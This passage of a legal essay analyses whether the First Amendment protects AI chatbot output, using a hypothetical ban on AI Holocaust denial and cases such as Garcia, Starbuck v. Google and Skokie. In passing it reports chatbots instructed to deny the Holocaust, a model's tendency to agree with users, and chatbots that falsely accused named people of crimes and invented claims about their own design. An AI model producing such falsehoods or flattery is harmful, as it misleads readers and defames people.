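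A ban on a model's output could still violate people's First Amendment rights. The developer might claim to be the model's editor, the user might claim to be speaking through it, and readers might claim a right to see what it writes. A challenger needs to win on only one of these claims.

### The developer as editor

The developer's claim relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had restricted how large social networks could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only some of the laws' applications. But the majority explained that a platform makes editorial choices when it decides which posts to carry in its main feed and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper's, even though other people wrote the posts.

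In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) extends this reasoning to AI developers. He considers their choices of training data, post-training aims and safeguards as expressive as a newspaper editor's choices. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, also argues that output could be the developer's speech, but puts more weight on users' rights.

Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks this misdescribes what developers do. He contrasts them with the designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state. The designer built the game to convey a message. Developers of general models want a system that can write about almost anything, including subjects they know nothing about and opinions they reject. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western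 corn rootworm, but OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say about it. Salib regards any match between an answer and a developer's opinion as coincidence.

Salib accepts that post-training can give a model certain values, but argues that this does not make the model's outputs the developer's speech. Similarly, a mother who teaches her child to be kind is not speaking when the child says he loves his aunt, whom she may dislike. Most developers are companies, but Salib reads *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) as giving companies speech rights only because the people in them have those rights. On this reading, a company cannot claim an output as its speech if it is no human's speech.

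This argument is stronger for questions about rootworms than for the subjects legislators worry about. Developers give no thought to most questions a model will answer, but they write rules for a few sensitive ones. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, is an extreme case. WIRED reported in February 2024 that Gab had launched chatbots instructed to deny the Holocaust. Salib doubts that even deliberate training turns output into the developer's message, because a model trained to have Buddhist values would still mostly answer questions about the weather, the Beatles and mathematics. But the model statute regulates only one subject, and on that subject Gab chose a message and worked to get it into the output, which is very close to what Salib requires of a speaker.

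A developer that wants its model to deny the Holocaust has the best First Amendment claim, because it can present the denial as its own editorial choice. xAI would have much more trouble saying that about Grok's Auschwitz post, since Grok later posted a correction.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about how much human choice editorial protection requires. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts taking a certain position on public health and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if nobody reviews each removal. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what is hateful, and she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice in that case.

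Barrett did not answer her question. Barthold rejects its premise, arguing that requiring a human choice behind each output would be legally wrong and unworkable. Such a rule would certainly be hard to administer, since a model produces millions of answers a day and its developer made some sort of choice about all of them.

Her distinction is still useful for the model statute. A developer's decision that its model must never deny the Holocaust, or may do so only in fiction, looks like a human choice that software carries out, but a denialist sentence that the model produces despite those rules does not. The statute would override a decision to allow denial in fiction, which gives the developer a reasonable claim over output (b), the speech for a novelist's character. In (a), where the model states unprompted that the gas chambers were for disinfection, most developers would have to argue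 that liability for mistakes makes them overcautious about everything else.

### The user who speaks through a model

Sunstein imagines a government that bans AI-made text criticising the president. He argues that if someone asks a model for such a text, the government is regulating that person, because AI is only the person's instrument. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson likewise describe AI as a tool for speaking that deserves full protection, as the internet does.

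Salib thinks users are usually conversing with a model rather than speaking through it. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, Betty is the author, and if the poem wrongly says the traditional recipe contains cream, the mistake is Betty's. Users mostly want a model to produce something they have not thought of. This is true even when the request is detailed, because they still do not know what they will get.

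Salib makes two exceptions. A user who tells a model to repeat her words exactly is using it as a scribe, and a user who reads a slogan written by a model and posts it has adopted it as her own. He does not think the second exception is a problem for rules on output, because people can still publish a text that a model is barred from producing.

Supreme Court precedent gives this distinction little support. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. In 1983 the Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither paper nor ink is speech. A state that may not ban a novel should not be able to suppress it by banning the steps needed to produce it.

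Salib allows some protection for AI as a tool. He compares using AI for proofreading and brainstorming to using a loudspeaker or camping in a park as a protest, both of which governments can regulate under intermediate scrutiny. But the loudspeaker rules that courts have upheld limit volume, whatever the speaker says. A ban on using loudspeakers for Holocaust denial would instead restrict speech based on its content.

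The novelist in (b) has a strong claim as a user because she chose the character, his beliefs and the scene's purpose, and she will probably cut and rewrite the model's output. Her claim would be weaker if she typed one line and printed the result, though she would still have decided to put the speech in her novel. The user in (a) has no such claim, because he asked an open question about Auschwitz and was not trying to tell anyone anything.

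### The reader's right to receive information

The best argument for (a) rests on the reader's rights. Barthold begins with it because it does not depend on finding a human author. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court sided with a Jehovah's Witness whom an Ohio town had punished for handing out leaflets door to door. It held that freedom of speech includes a right to receive literature, and that householders, not the town, should decide whether to accept it.

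*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer analogy to AI. A federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review* without sending the card. The Chinese publisher had no First Amendment rights, so the Court relied on Lamont's and struck the law down without considering whether the magazine was true.

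In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home, citing a right to receive information and ideas. Barthold admits that the opinion also relies heavily on privacy. The Court later refused to infer from *Stanley* a right to sell or distribute obscene films to people who may lawfully own them. This limits the case's value here, because the model statute restricts suppliers of AI systems, not their users.

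A state could therefore argue that readers have a right only to what remains after it regulates the supplier. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would then stock only what he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. The model statute doesn't require knowledge either. A cautious company might respond by refusing all difficult questions about the camps, which would affect the teacher's summary in (c) and the historians' dispute in (e). The comparison is imperfect because the books had human authors with rights of their own.

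Readers could probably sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a broad claim that anyone who follows social media may challenge government pressure on platforms, and required a concrete connection between the listener and a particular speaker. A regular user of a particular chatbot should be able to show that connection easily, if a court accepts a chatbot in place of a speaker.

Salib accepts that readers have rights but thinks those rights are weak when nobody with rights is speaking. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford and elsewhere. The government refused him a visa under a law that excluded advocates of communism. Mandel had no right to enter, so the case depended on the academics' wish to hear him. The Court acknowledged their First Amendment interest but ruled against them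 because the government had given a "legitimate and bona fide" reason.

Sunstein considers *Mandel* an extremely narrow immigration case. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a union organiser over his links to communism. The organiser lived in the United States and had speech rights, and the Court treated the government much more strictly than in *Mandel*. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. California had stopped journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, so Salib reads the case as involving only the right to listen, and the state won without having to show a compelling interest.

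*Pell* helps the model statute less than it first appears to. The justices stressed that prisoners could still write letters and receive visitors, and that the rule did not discriminate by content. *Mandel* does involve a disfavoured ideology, but the government barred only Mandel himself from the country, and Americans could still read his books. When the Court upheld President Trump's travel ban in 2018, it again treated *Mandel* as a case about who may enter the country.

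The disagreement over *Lamont* is closer. Salib says the case was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, and the justices did worry that teachers and officials would be afraid to send the card. But the justices described the card requirement as a limit on the addressee's First Amendment rights. It would be strange if the government could stop Lamont's magazine from arriving at all when it could not make him send a card to get it.

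Barthold calls *Mandel* "a wash", which seems about right. The cases establish that readers can have a First Amendment right to receive material even when its source has no First Amendment rights. It is unsettled how strong that right is against a ban on a particular message, because the Supreme Court has never decided such a case about text that no person wrote.

### Words that nobody meant

David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that speech requires an intention to communicate, which a language model lacks. If its output is not speech, a reader has no First Amendment right to receive it. They add that protecting this output would do little for self-government or self-expression and would make harmful systems harder to regulate.

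A legal clinic at the University of Colorado (TLPC) made a similar case in a brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. By the clinic's own summary, it argued that a model generates text by statistical methods and has no expressive purpose. The clinic also compared the issue to copyright, which does not protect work without a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025. But copyright exists to reward authors, and First Amendment protection has never depended on it. A state could not forbid people to print a historical fact, for example, even though nobody can copyright one.

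When someone claims that an act such as burning a flag is speech, the Supreme Court asks whether the person meant to convey a message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. In *Garcia*, the company replied that this test does not apply to words, which it called "pure speech", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company's argument has some support, since the Court has said that a Jackson Pollock painting or Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" needs no clear message to qualify as speech. However, Pollock and Carroll both meant to make something, and none of these precedents deals with words that nobody meant.

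Other precedents concern what the audience receives. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), a case about corporate spending on a referendum, the Court said the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on its source. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it saw a strong argument that records of doctors' prescriptions are speech, though the pharmacies that compiled them were not trying to express anything. Both cases involved people or companies that wanted to use the information, so a court could distinguish them from a case about what an AI model writes.

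Salib also disagrees with the intention argument, though he reaches a similar conclusion about protection. He thinks AI output resembles speech in every way that matters to a reader, because it can pose a hypothesis, make a political claim or help someone form an opinion. He also doubts that anyone can be confident about what a model experiences. His only objection to protecting the output is that the apparent speaker has no rights. This seems the better approach, because a reader can learn from a text whether or not its author had a mind, and judges are poorly placed to decide which machines have one.

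Lawrence Lessig raised the problem before ChatGPT existed, in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2021). He distinguished programs that carry out their makers' choices from machines that choose what to say in ways no human could have specified in advance. He argued that the First Amendment should not protect speech from the second group, partly because it could overwhelm democratic debate, but conceded that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would probably protect it. His argument therefore gives the Supreme Court a good reason to reconsider the doctrine, but lower courts have to apply it as it stands.

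### The first rulings

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers. The best-known trial court ruling is *Garcia*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, a major investor.

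Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit would violate the public's right to receive speech. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. But she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech.

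Conway held only that the company had not shown, at the start of the case, that its chatbot's output was speech, and she left open the possibility of deciding otherwise on fuller evidence. The headline of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates that ruling. The case also did not involve a ban. Garcia was seeking damages for a product that she considered badly designed, and Conway allowed the product claims only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed.

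The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, urged a higher court to review the ruling immediately. FIRE argued that putting words together to convey information is the essence of speech, and that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule on the question. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, but it shows that a court may not find it obvious that the First Amendment covers what an AI model writes.

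On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila drew on the questions that *Moody* left open when he refused to block SB 976, a California law restricting "addictive feeds", which select posts for a minor based on past behaviour. Platforms need a parent's consent to show these feeds and, by default, may show them for only an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had asked him to block the law while they challenged it, but he found that they were unlikely to win on the First Amendment.

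Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that Judge Davila wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors like cats. He reasoned that removing posts about self-harm is different because that decision expresses a moral judgement.

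Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises Davila and a few other judges for relying so heavily on a question that Barrett raised but did not explore. The *Moody* majority expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so Davila was free to decide the point but had no Supreme Court ruling to support him.

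His reasoning would only partly help a developer. A model's answer about Auschwitz is not a ranking of other people's posts, and a developer's rule against denial expresses a moral judgement of a kind he considered protected. But he might well see no human judgement in a denialist answer that comes from statistical prediction, or from a model's tendency to agree with its user. That would defeat the developer's claim in (a) but leave the reader's claim open.

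Another test may come from a federal lawsuit in Tallahassee, Florida. Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, Tiru Chabba. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate.

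OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The court does not appear to have ruled on the First Amendment question by early December 2026, and it might never need to. If OpenAI had no duty to Chabba, Joshi loses whether or not ChatGPT's answers are speech. And a duty to report a threat would restrict what ChatGPT may write much less than the model statute would.

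### How far a state could go without coverage

If courts decided that AI output is not speech and that nobody else's speech rights were at stake, they would test the model statute as they test an ordinary business regulation. The state would need only a legitimate aim and a rational connection between the aim and the law. A ban meant to reduce antisemitism would easily meet that standard. The state could ban both (a) and (b) without evidence that either output harms anyone.

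A few limits would remain. A criminal law has to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and a developer could argue that "grossly minimises" is too vague. The First Amendment would still protect the novelist's finished book, so she could write the denier's speech herself and publish it, but the state could prevent a model from helping her draft it.

A legislature with the power to forbid AI models from denying the Holocaust could use the same power on any other subject, and could even forbid an accurate account of some other atrocity. Sunstein imagines two such laws, "No bot may speak ill of the president" and "No bot shall refer to or use critical race theory." He calls it an "abhorrent conclusion" that government could regulate AI speech however it liked, because AI is becoming an important source of speech. A democracy could then do what China's draft rules of 2023 proposed.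 A state could also dictate what models must say. Barthold compares this to the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where new histories replace the old ones, but he adds that a government could have a model altered faster and without anyone noticing. He cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of Americans said they used AI to find information.

Sunstein considers three ways to avoid this result. First, courts could say that the First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination whoever or whatever is speaking, since its text does not mention human speakers. He objects that a law violates the amendment only if it violates somebody's rights. Second, courts could rely on the rights of the people who make or use AI, but he says this becomes difficult as systems grow more independent. If the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, he writes, it probably would not violate Dr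 Frankenstein's rights. Third, courts could rely on the rights of listeners and readers, which he considers crucial. He is confident that a ban on AI criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, though he says the courts have not settled whether people have a right to read what AI writes.

A legal position can be right even if its consequences are disastrous, and Salib's proposal would avoid the worst of them. He wants legislators to be able to ban AI help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and thinks strict scrutiny would force them to draft such laws too narrowly. But he would still require the government to justify any rule that restricts what people can read or the tools they use to speak.

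Salib's approach gives no clear answer on Holocaust denial. He expects laws against false output to survive fairly easily if they police accuracy rather than orthodoxy, but he is much less sure about laws against racist and bigoted output. *Mandel* suggests that a state might single out a viewpoint if it could point to concrete harm and not just to how repellent the view is, though Salib concedes that the case may have depended on immigration and national security. The model statute belongs to both categories, because it targets a proven falsehood that is also an antisemitic opinion. It is hardly an even-handed accuracy rule, since a model could deny any other atrocity, or invent one, without breaking it.

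Salib finds more support for bans on bigoted output if courts treat AI as a tool. He cites *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), which upheld a longer sentence for an attacker who had chosen his victim by race. The analogy is weak because the state could punish the beating in that case whatever the attacker believed, while the only thing wrong with a denialist output is its content. Salib advises cautious legislators to write broader rules that do not single out bigotry. For Holocaust denial, that might mean a general ban on false statements about history, which would also catch innocent mistakes such as the wrong death toll in (d).

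The result for (a) and (b) depends on how a court classifies the output:

| Classification | What the state must show | (a) Denial volunteered by the model | (b) Speech for the novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not speech, and no one else's rights at stake | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Ban stands | Ban on generating it stands, but she may write and publish it herself |
| Speech from a source without rights, which readers may want to receive | A genuine and legitimate reason, and perhaps more if the law targets a viewpoint | Ban might stand if *Mandel* applies beyond immigration | Uncertain, and the reason is harder to give for fiction |
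| A tool for human speech | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a reasonable fit | Poor match, because the user was not trying to speak | Ban probably fails |
| Fully protected speech | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring, unless an exception applies | Depends on the remaining premises | Ban very probably fails |

The First Amendment most likely covers (b) in full, because a human author is using the model to write a novel and readers will receive the result as hers. Coverage of (a) is also more likely than not, but it depends mostly on the reader's right to receive information from a source that has no rights. A state defending the model statute on this premise would do best to exempt fiction, which would keep the novelist out of the case, and argue only about (a).

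## Whether Holocaust denial falls within an exception to free speech protection

Even if the First Amendment covers what an AI model writes, a state could ban Holocaust denial by AI if denial belonged to an unprotected category. The U.S. Supreme Court recognises only a few such categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, four justices listed them as incitement, obscenity, defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, fighting words, child pornography, fraud, true threats, and speech that presents a grave and imminent threat. The list does not include hate speech or false statements in general.

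Sunstein argues that speech that is unprotected when a person writes it is also unprotected when an AI model produces it. But he doubts that a legislature could ban AI from producing all unprotected speech, because the doctrine is so complex that such a law might be too vague to enforce. A state therefore has to pick a category of unprotected speech and show that Holocaust denial meets the definition.

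### Incitement, true threats, defamation and fraud

The modern definition of incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In 1973 the Court relied on the imminence requirement to protect an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later".

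A true threat is a serious expression of an intention to commit unlawful violence against someone, whether or not the speaker plans to carry it out. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of them telling her to die. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others might well take his words as a threat and sent them anyway.

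Defamation law varies between states. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party would understand it as defamatory, and it caused injury. The First Amendment also requires fault. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence.

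Summarising the Court's precedents in *United States v. Alvarez*, Alito (2012) writes that fraud requires a speaker to knowingly make a false statement of a material fact, intend to mislead the listener, and succeed in misleading them. Fraud statutes typically also require that the victim relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

None of the five test outputs meets any of these definitions. In (a), the model's claim about disinfection is false, but it does not urge or threaten violence, accuse a particular person or persuade the reader to hand over money. The denier in (b) might call for violence, but only as a character in a novel. The teacher's summary in (c) answers each false claim. Nobody intended the wrong death toll in (d) to deceive, and the historians' dispute in (e) is about how to interpret evidence.

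If the model in (a) added that a named, living survivor had invented her testimony for money, it would be making a defamatory statement about an identifiable person. Repeating that accusation in (c) could also create liability. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh 2024) explains that people who repeat an accusation are generally liable even if they print the denial next to it. A summary for the teacher should therefore state that the accusation is false, not just present both sides. The novelist would usually be safe because readers do not take a character's speech as a factual claim by the author, though novels have occasionally defamed recognisable people.

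### Whose state of mind counts

All four exceptions depend partly on what somebody knew or intended. A court may not recognise an AI model as having a state of mind, so it would have to identify a person who had the required knowledge or intent.

The user is often the easiest person to hold liable. Someone who asks a model for a threatening letter and sends it to a survivor has made the threat himself. When nobody asked for the unlawful content, Sunstein thinks a court could still order the people who control the model to stop it from producing that content. Making them pay damages is harder if they did not know what the model would write. He would then ask whether they were reckless or negligent, and he compares the problem to holding a manufacturer liable for a defective product.

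A company does not know in advance that its model will produce a false claim that a particular person committed a crime. Volokh thinks that the company does know once the victim reports the claim, and that it may then act with actual malice if it fails to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. For private victims, a court could find negligence if the company could reasonably have used a safer design. The parties would then have to argue about which alternative designs existed and how well they worked.

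| Exception | Required state of mind | Where a court might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Intent to produce imminent lawless action | A user who spreads the text, or a developer who built the model for that purpose |
| True threats | At least recklessness about how others will take the words | A user who sends the message |
| Defamation of a public figure | Knowledge of falsity, or reckless disregard for the truth | A responsible employee who ignored a specific complaint |
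| Defamation of a private person | Usually at least negligence | A developer that rejected a reasonable safer design |
| Fraud | Knowledge of falsity and intent to mislead | A user or operator who profits from the deception |

The model statute has no such requirement, even though courts insist on one partly to protect honest speakers who make mistakes.

### Starbuck's case against Google

Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google is the clearest example of how courts might handle a machine's state of mind. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, whom Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) identifies as Richard Spencer. Starbuck complained publicly on X, and a Google employee tried to help him but later told him that she had failed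 and was resigning. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

Starbuck sued in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after those letters. They included false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and that he shot a man in the leg. Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit but did not argue that the statements were true. It also accepted, for the purposes of its request, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

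On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let the whole suit proceed. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove actual malice. Because Google is a company, he must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Google objected that he had written to its lawyers, not the engineers who control the model. Adams replied that building and managing AI is a team effort, and that she could not rule out that the legal department included people responsible for policing the model's output. She thought it possible that the letters had described the same falsehoods and that the people responsible had read them and done nothing.

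Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the error. Adams distinguished the case because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas she had no record of what warnings Google's users had seen. Volokh doubts that general warnings should protect AI companies, because a newspaper cannot escape liability by printing on its front page that some of its stories may be wrong.

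Other parts of the ruling show how little Starbuck had to establish at this stage. He cited the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people like him. Adams would not dismiss either statement without evidence. Neither should carry much weight at trial, because a chatbot can invent details about its own design as easily as it can invent a criminal record. Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, a lower standard than federal courts use, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

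A federal judge in Illinois has also let part of a defamation suit over Google's AI Overviews go ahead. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says Google falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false claims continued long after he reported them.

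These suits suggest that a developer may be liable even if no person intended what the model wrote, particularly after a complaint. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, probably would not protect the developer either, because the model composes the text itself. But Starbuck and Keene could sue because the AI named them. If the Auschwitz Memorial complained to a developer about output (a), the developer would know that its model was spreading a falsehood, but the falsehood would still not be about any particular person.

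### Group libel

A state might try to avoid that problem by treating Holocaust denial as a libel of Jews in general. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law against group libel. Joseph Beauharnais led the White Circle League, a segregationist group in Chicago that handed out leaflets accusing Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes. Illinois fined him $200 under the law, which banned publications that portrayed the "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" of a racial or religious group and exposed it to contempt or caused disorder.

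Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a five-justice majority, reasoned that if a state may punish libel of one person, it may also punish libel of a defined group. He placed libel outside the First Amendment, so Illinois did not need to prove that the leaflets were about to cause violence. A claim that Jews invented the Holocaust to extort money from Germany would have fit the Illinois law well.

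The Supreme Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, largely because Illinois repealed the law in 1961 and few similar prosecutions have given the justices a reason to revisit the decision. But later decisions have rejected Frankfurter's assumptions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court held that libel law must comply with the First Amendment and that an Alabama official could not treat general criticism of the police as a libel of himself. The second holding gave constitutional weight to the requirement that a statement refer to the plaintiff. *Brandenburg* then made it much harder to punish speech because it might lead to violence. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the justices unanimously struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks and confirmed that there is no general exception for hate speech.

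Later opinions still cite *Beauharnais*, which can make it seem a stronger precedent than it is. Justice Alito cited it in 2012, but only for the uncontroversial point that states may punish libel. A lawyer defending the model statute could tell a trial judge that the case remains binding, but would have trouble finding a modern decision that relies on it to uphold a punishment for speech about a racial or religious group.

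### The Nazis and Skokie

The most direct test of *Beauharnais* came from Skokie, a Chicago suburb that was home to 5,000 Holocaust survivors, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Nazis Permitted To March In Skokie, Ill*. In 1977 Frank Collin, the leader of a small neo-Nazi party, announced that its members would demonstrate there in uniforms with swastikas. On 2 May the village passed ordinances to stop them. The ordinances required demonstrators to buy $350,000 of insurance and banned racist literature and military-style uniforms at demonstrations, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Collin v. Smith*. The American Civil Liberties Union represented Collin through David Goldberger, a Jewish lawyer.

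A federal judge struck the ordinances down, and in May 1978 an appeals court largely agreed with him. In *Collin v. Smith*, Judge Wilbur Pell (1978) doubted that *Beauharnais* had survived the later cases on incitement and offensive speech. He also distinguished *Beauharnais*, which had relied on the danger of disorder, because Skokie did not argue that the march would cause violence. Skokie argued instead that Nazi propaganda consisted of false statements of fact with no constitutional value. Pell answered that the ordinance was not limited to statements of fact, and that the First Amendment does not allow a government to declare an idea false. He accepted that the march would seriously distress survivors, but he could not separate that harm from the anger that protected speech often causes.

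The Supreme Court refused Skokie's request to put the ruling on hold. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist dissented in *Smith v. Collin* (1978), noting that the ruling was in tension with *Beauharnais* and that the Court had never "formally limited" the older case. Collin never marched in Skokie. He held two rallies in Chicago that summer, where large hostile crowds shouted his followers down, according to EBSCO's *Skokie, Illinois, Nazi march*. In October the Court declined to hear the village's appeal, again over Blackmun's objection. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Pell's opinion binds only the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

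The Skokie case makes it very hard to ban a Nazi march because of its message, but it does not quite decide whether a state may ban output (a), because a swastika expresses an ideology, while the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection is a false statement of fact.

### Lies about medals and lies about history

At his first public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said he was a retired marine who had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to claim a military medal falsely, with up to a year in prison for lies about the Medal of Honor. The government argued that false statements have no First Amendment value in themselves.

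The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Act 6–3, but no opinion won a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, explained that earlier opinions calling falsehoods worthless had concerned defamation, fraud or some other recognised harm, and that the Court had never upheld a law that "targets falsity and nothing more". If Congress could punish this lie, it could compile a list of subjects on which lying was a crime, and Kennedy saw no clear limit to that power. He applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the Act did not survive it.

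Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred intermediate scrutiny. He thought easily verifiable lies contributed less to public debate than true statements. But he noted that laws against lying usually require proof of harm or apply only where harm is likely, as perjury laws do. The Stolen Valor Act had no such limits and applied even to boasting in a bar. According to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez*, Congress passed a narrower version in 2013 that covers only lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

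Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the Act. He thought false statements of fact deserve protection only when punishing them would discourage valuable speech. But he thought that danger was too great for several subjects, including philosophy, religion, science and history. He asked how certain a state must be that a statement about the past is false before it may ban it, and who should decide. Even where scholars largely agree, he wrote, letting people challenge the consensus without fear of reprisal helps establish the truth.

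This warning is hardest to apply to Holocaust denial, because Alito's question about certainty is easy to answer. A court can recognise the gassings at Auschwitz as beyond reasonable dispute without a Ministry of Truth to establish them. In 1981 a California judge, Thomas Johnson, accepted without requiring proof that the Nazis had gassed Jews there in the summer of 1944. Mel Mermelstein, a survivor, had brought the lawsuit after a denialist organisation challenged him to prove the gassings for a reward of $50,000.

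Alito's other question is harder to answer, because under the model statute legislators and prosecutors would decide what counts as grossly minimising the Holocaust. Alito also defended the Stolen Valor Act on grounds that mostly do not apply here. The Act covered facts that were easy to prove and within the speaker's own knowledge, punished only deliberate lies, excluded drama and satire, and did not favour a political viewpoint. The model statute shares only the focus on facts that are easy to prove.

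Neither Breyer nor Alito had to discuss history to decide the case, so their remarks do not bind lower courts. Many of those courts treat Breyer's opinion as controlling because it gave the narrower reason for striking down the Act. Following his opinion would not help the state much, since Breyer observed that laws against false statements about history have often called for strict scrutiny. All nine justices either rejected the general argument that falsehood is unprotected or warned against applying it to history. Germany's Constitutional Court took the opposite approach in 1994, when it held that freedom of opinion does not protect Holocaust denial because the denial is demonstrably untrue.

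### Why courts are unlikely to create a new exception

A state could concede that Holocaust denial fits no existing exception and ask the courts to recognize a new one. The federal government tried this in *United States v. Stevens* (2010). Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights, and prosecutors charged him under a law against trading in depictions of animal cruelty. The government proposed that courts decide whether a kind of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society.

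The Court called the proposal "startling and dangerous" and struck the law down by eight votes to one. It said the First Amendment already reflects a judgement that the benefits of limiting the government outweigh the costs. Judges may recognise an exception that earlier cases overlooked, but only with evidence of a long tradition of banning that kind of speech. California could not show such a tradition for violent video games in *Brown* a year later, nor could the government for lies in general in *Alvarez*.

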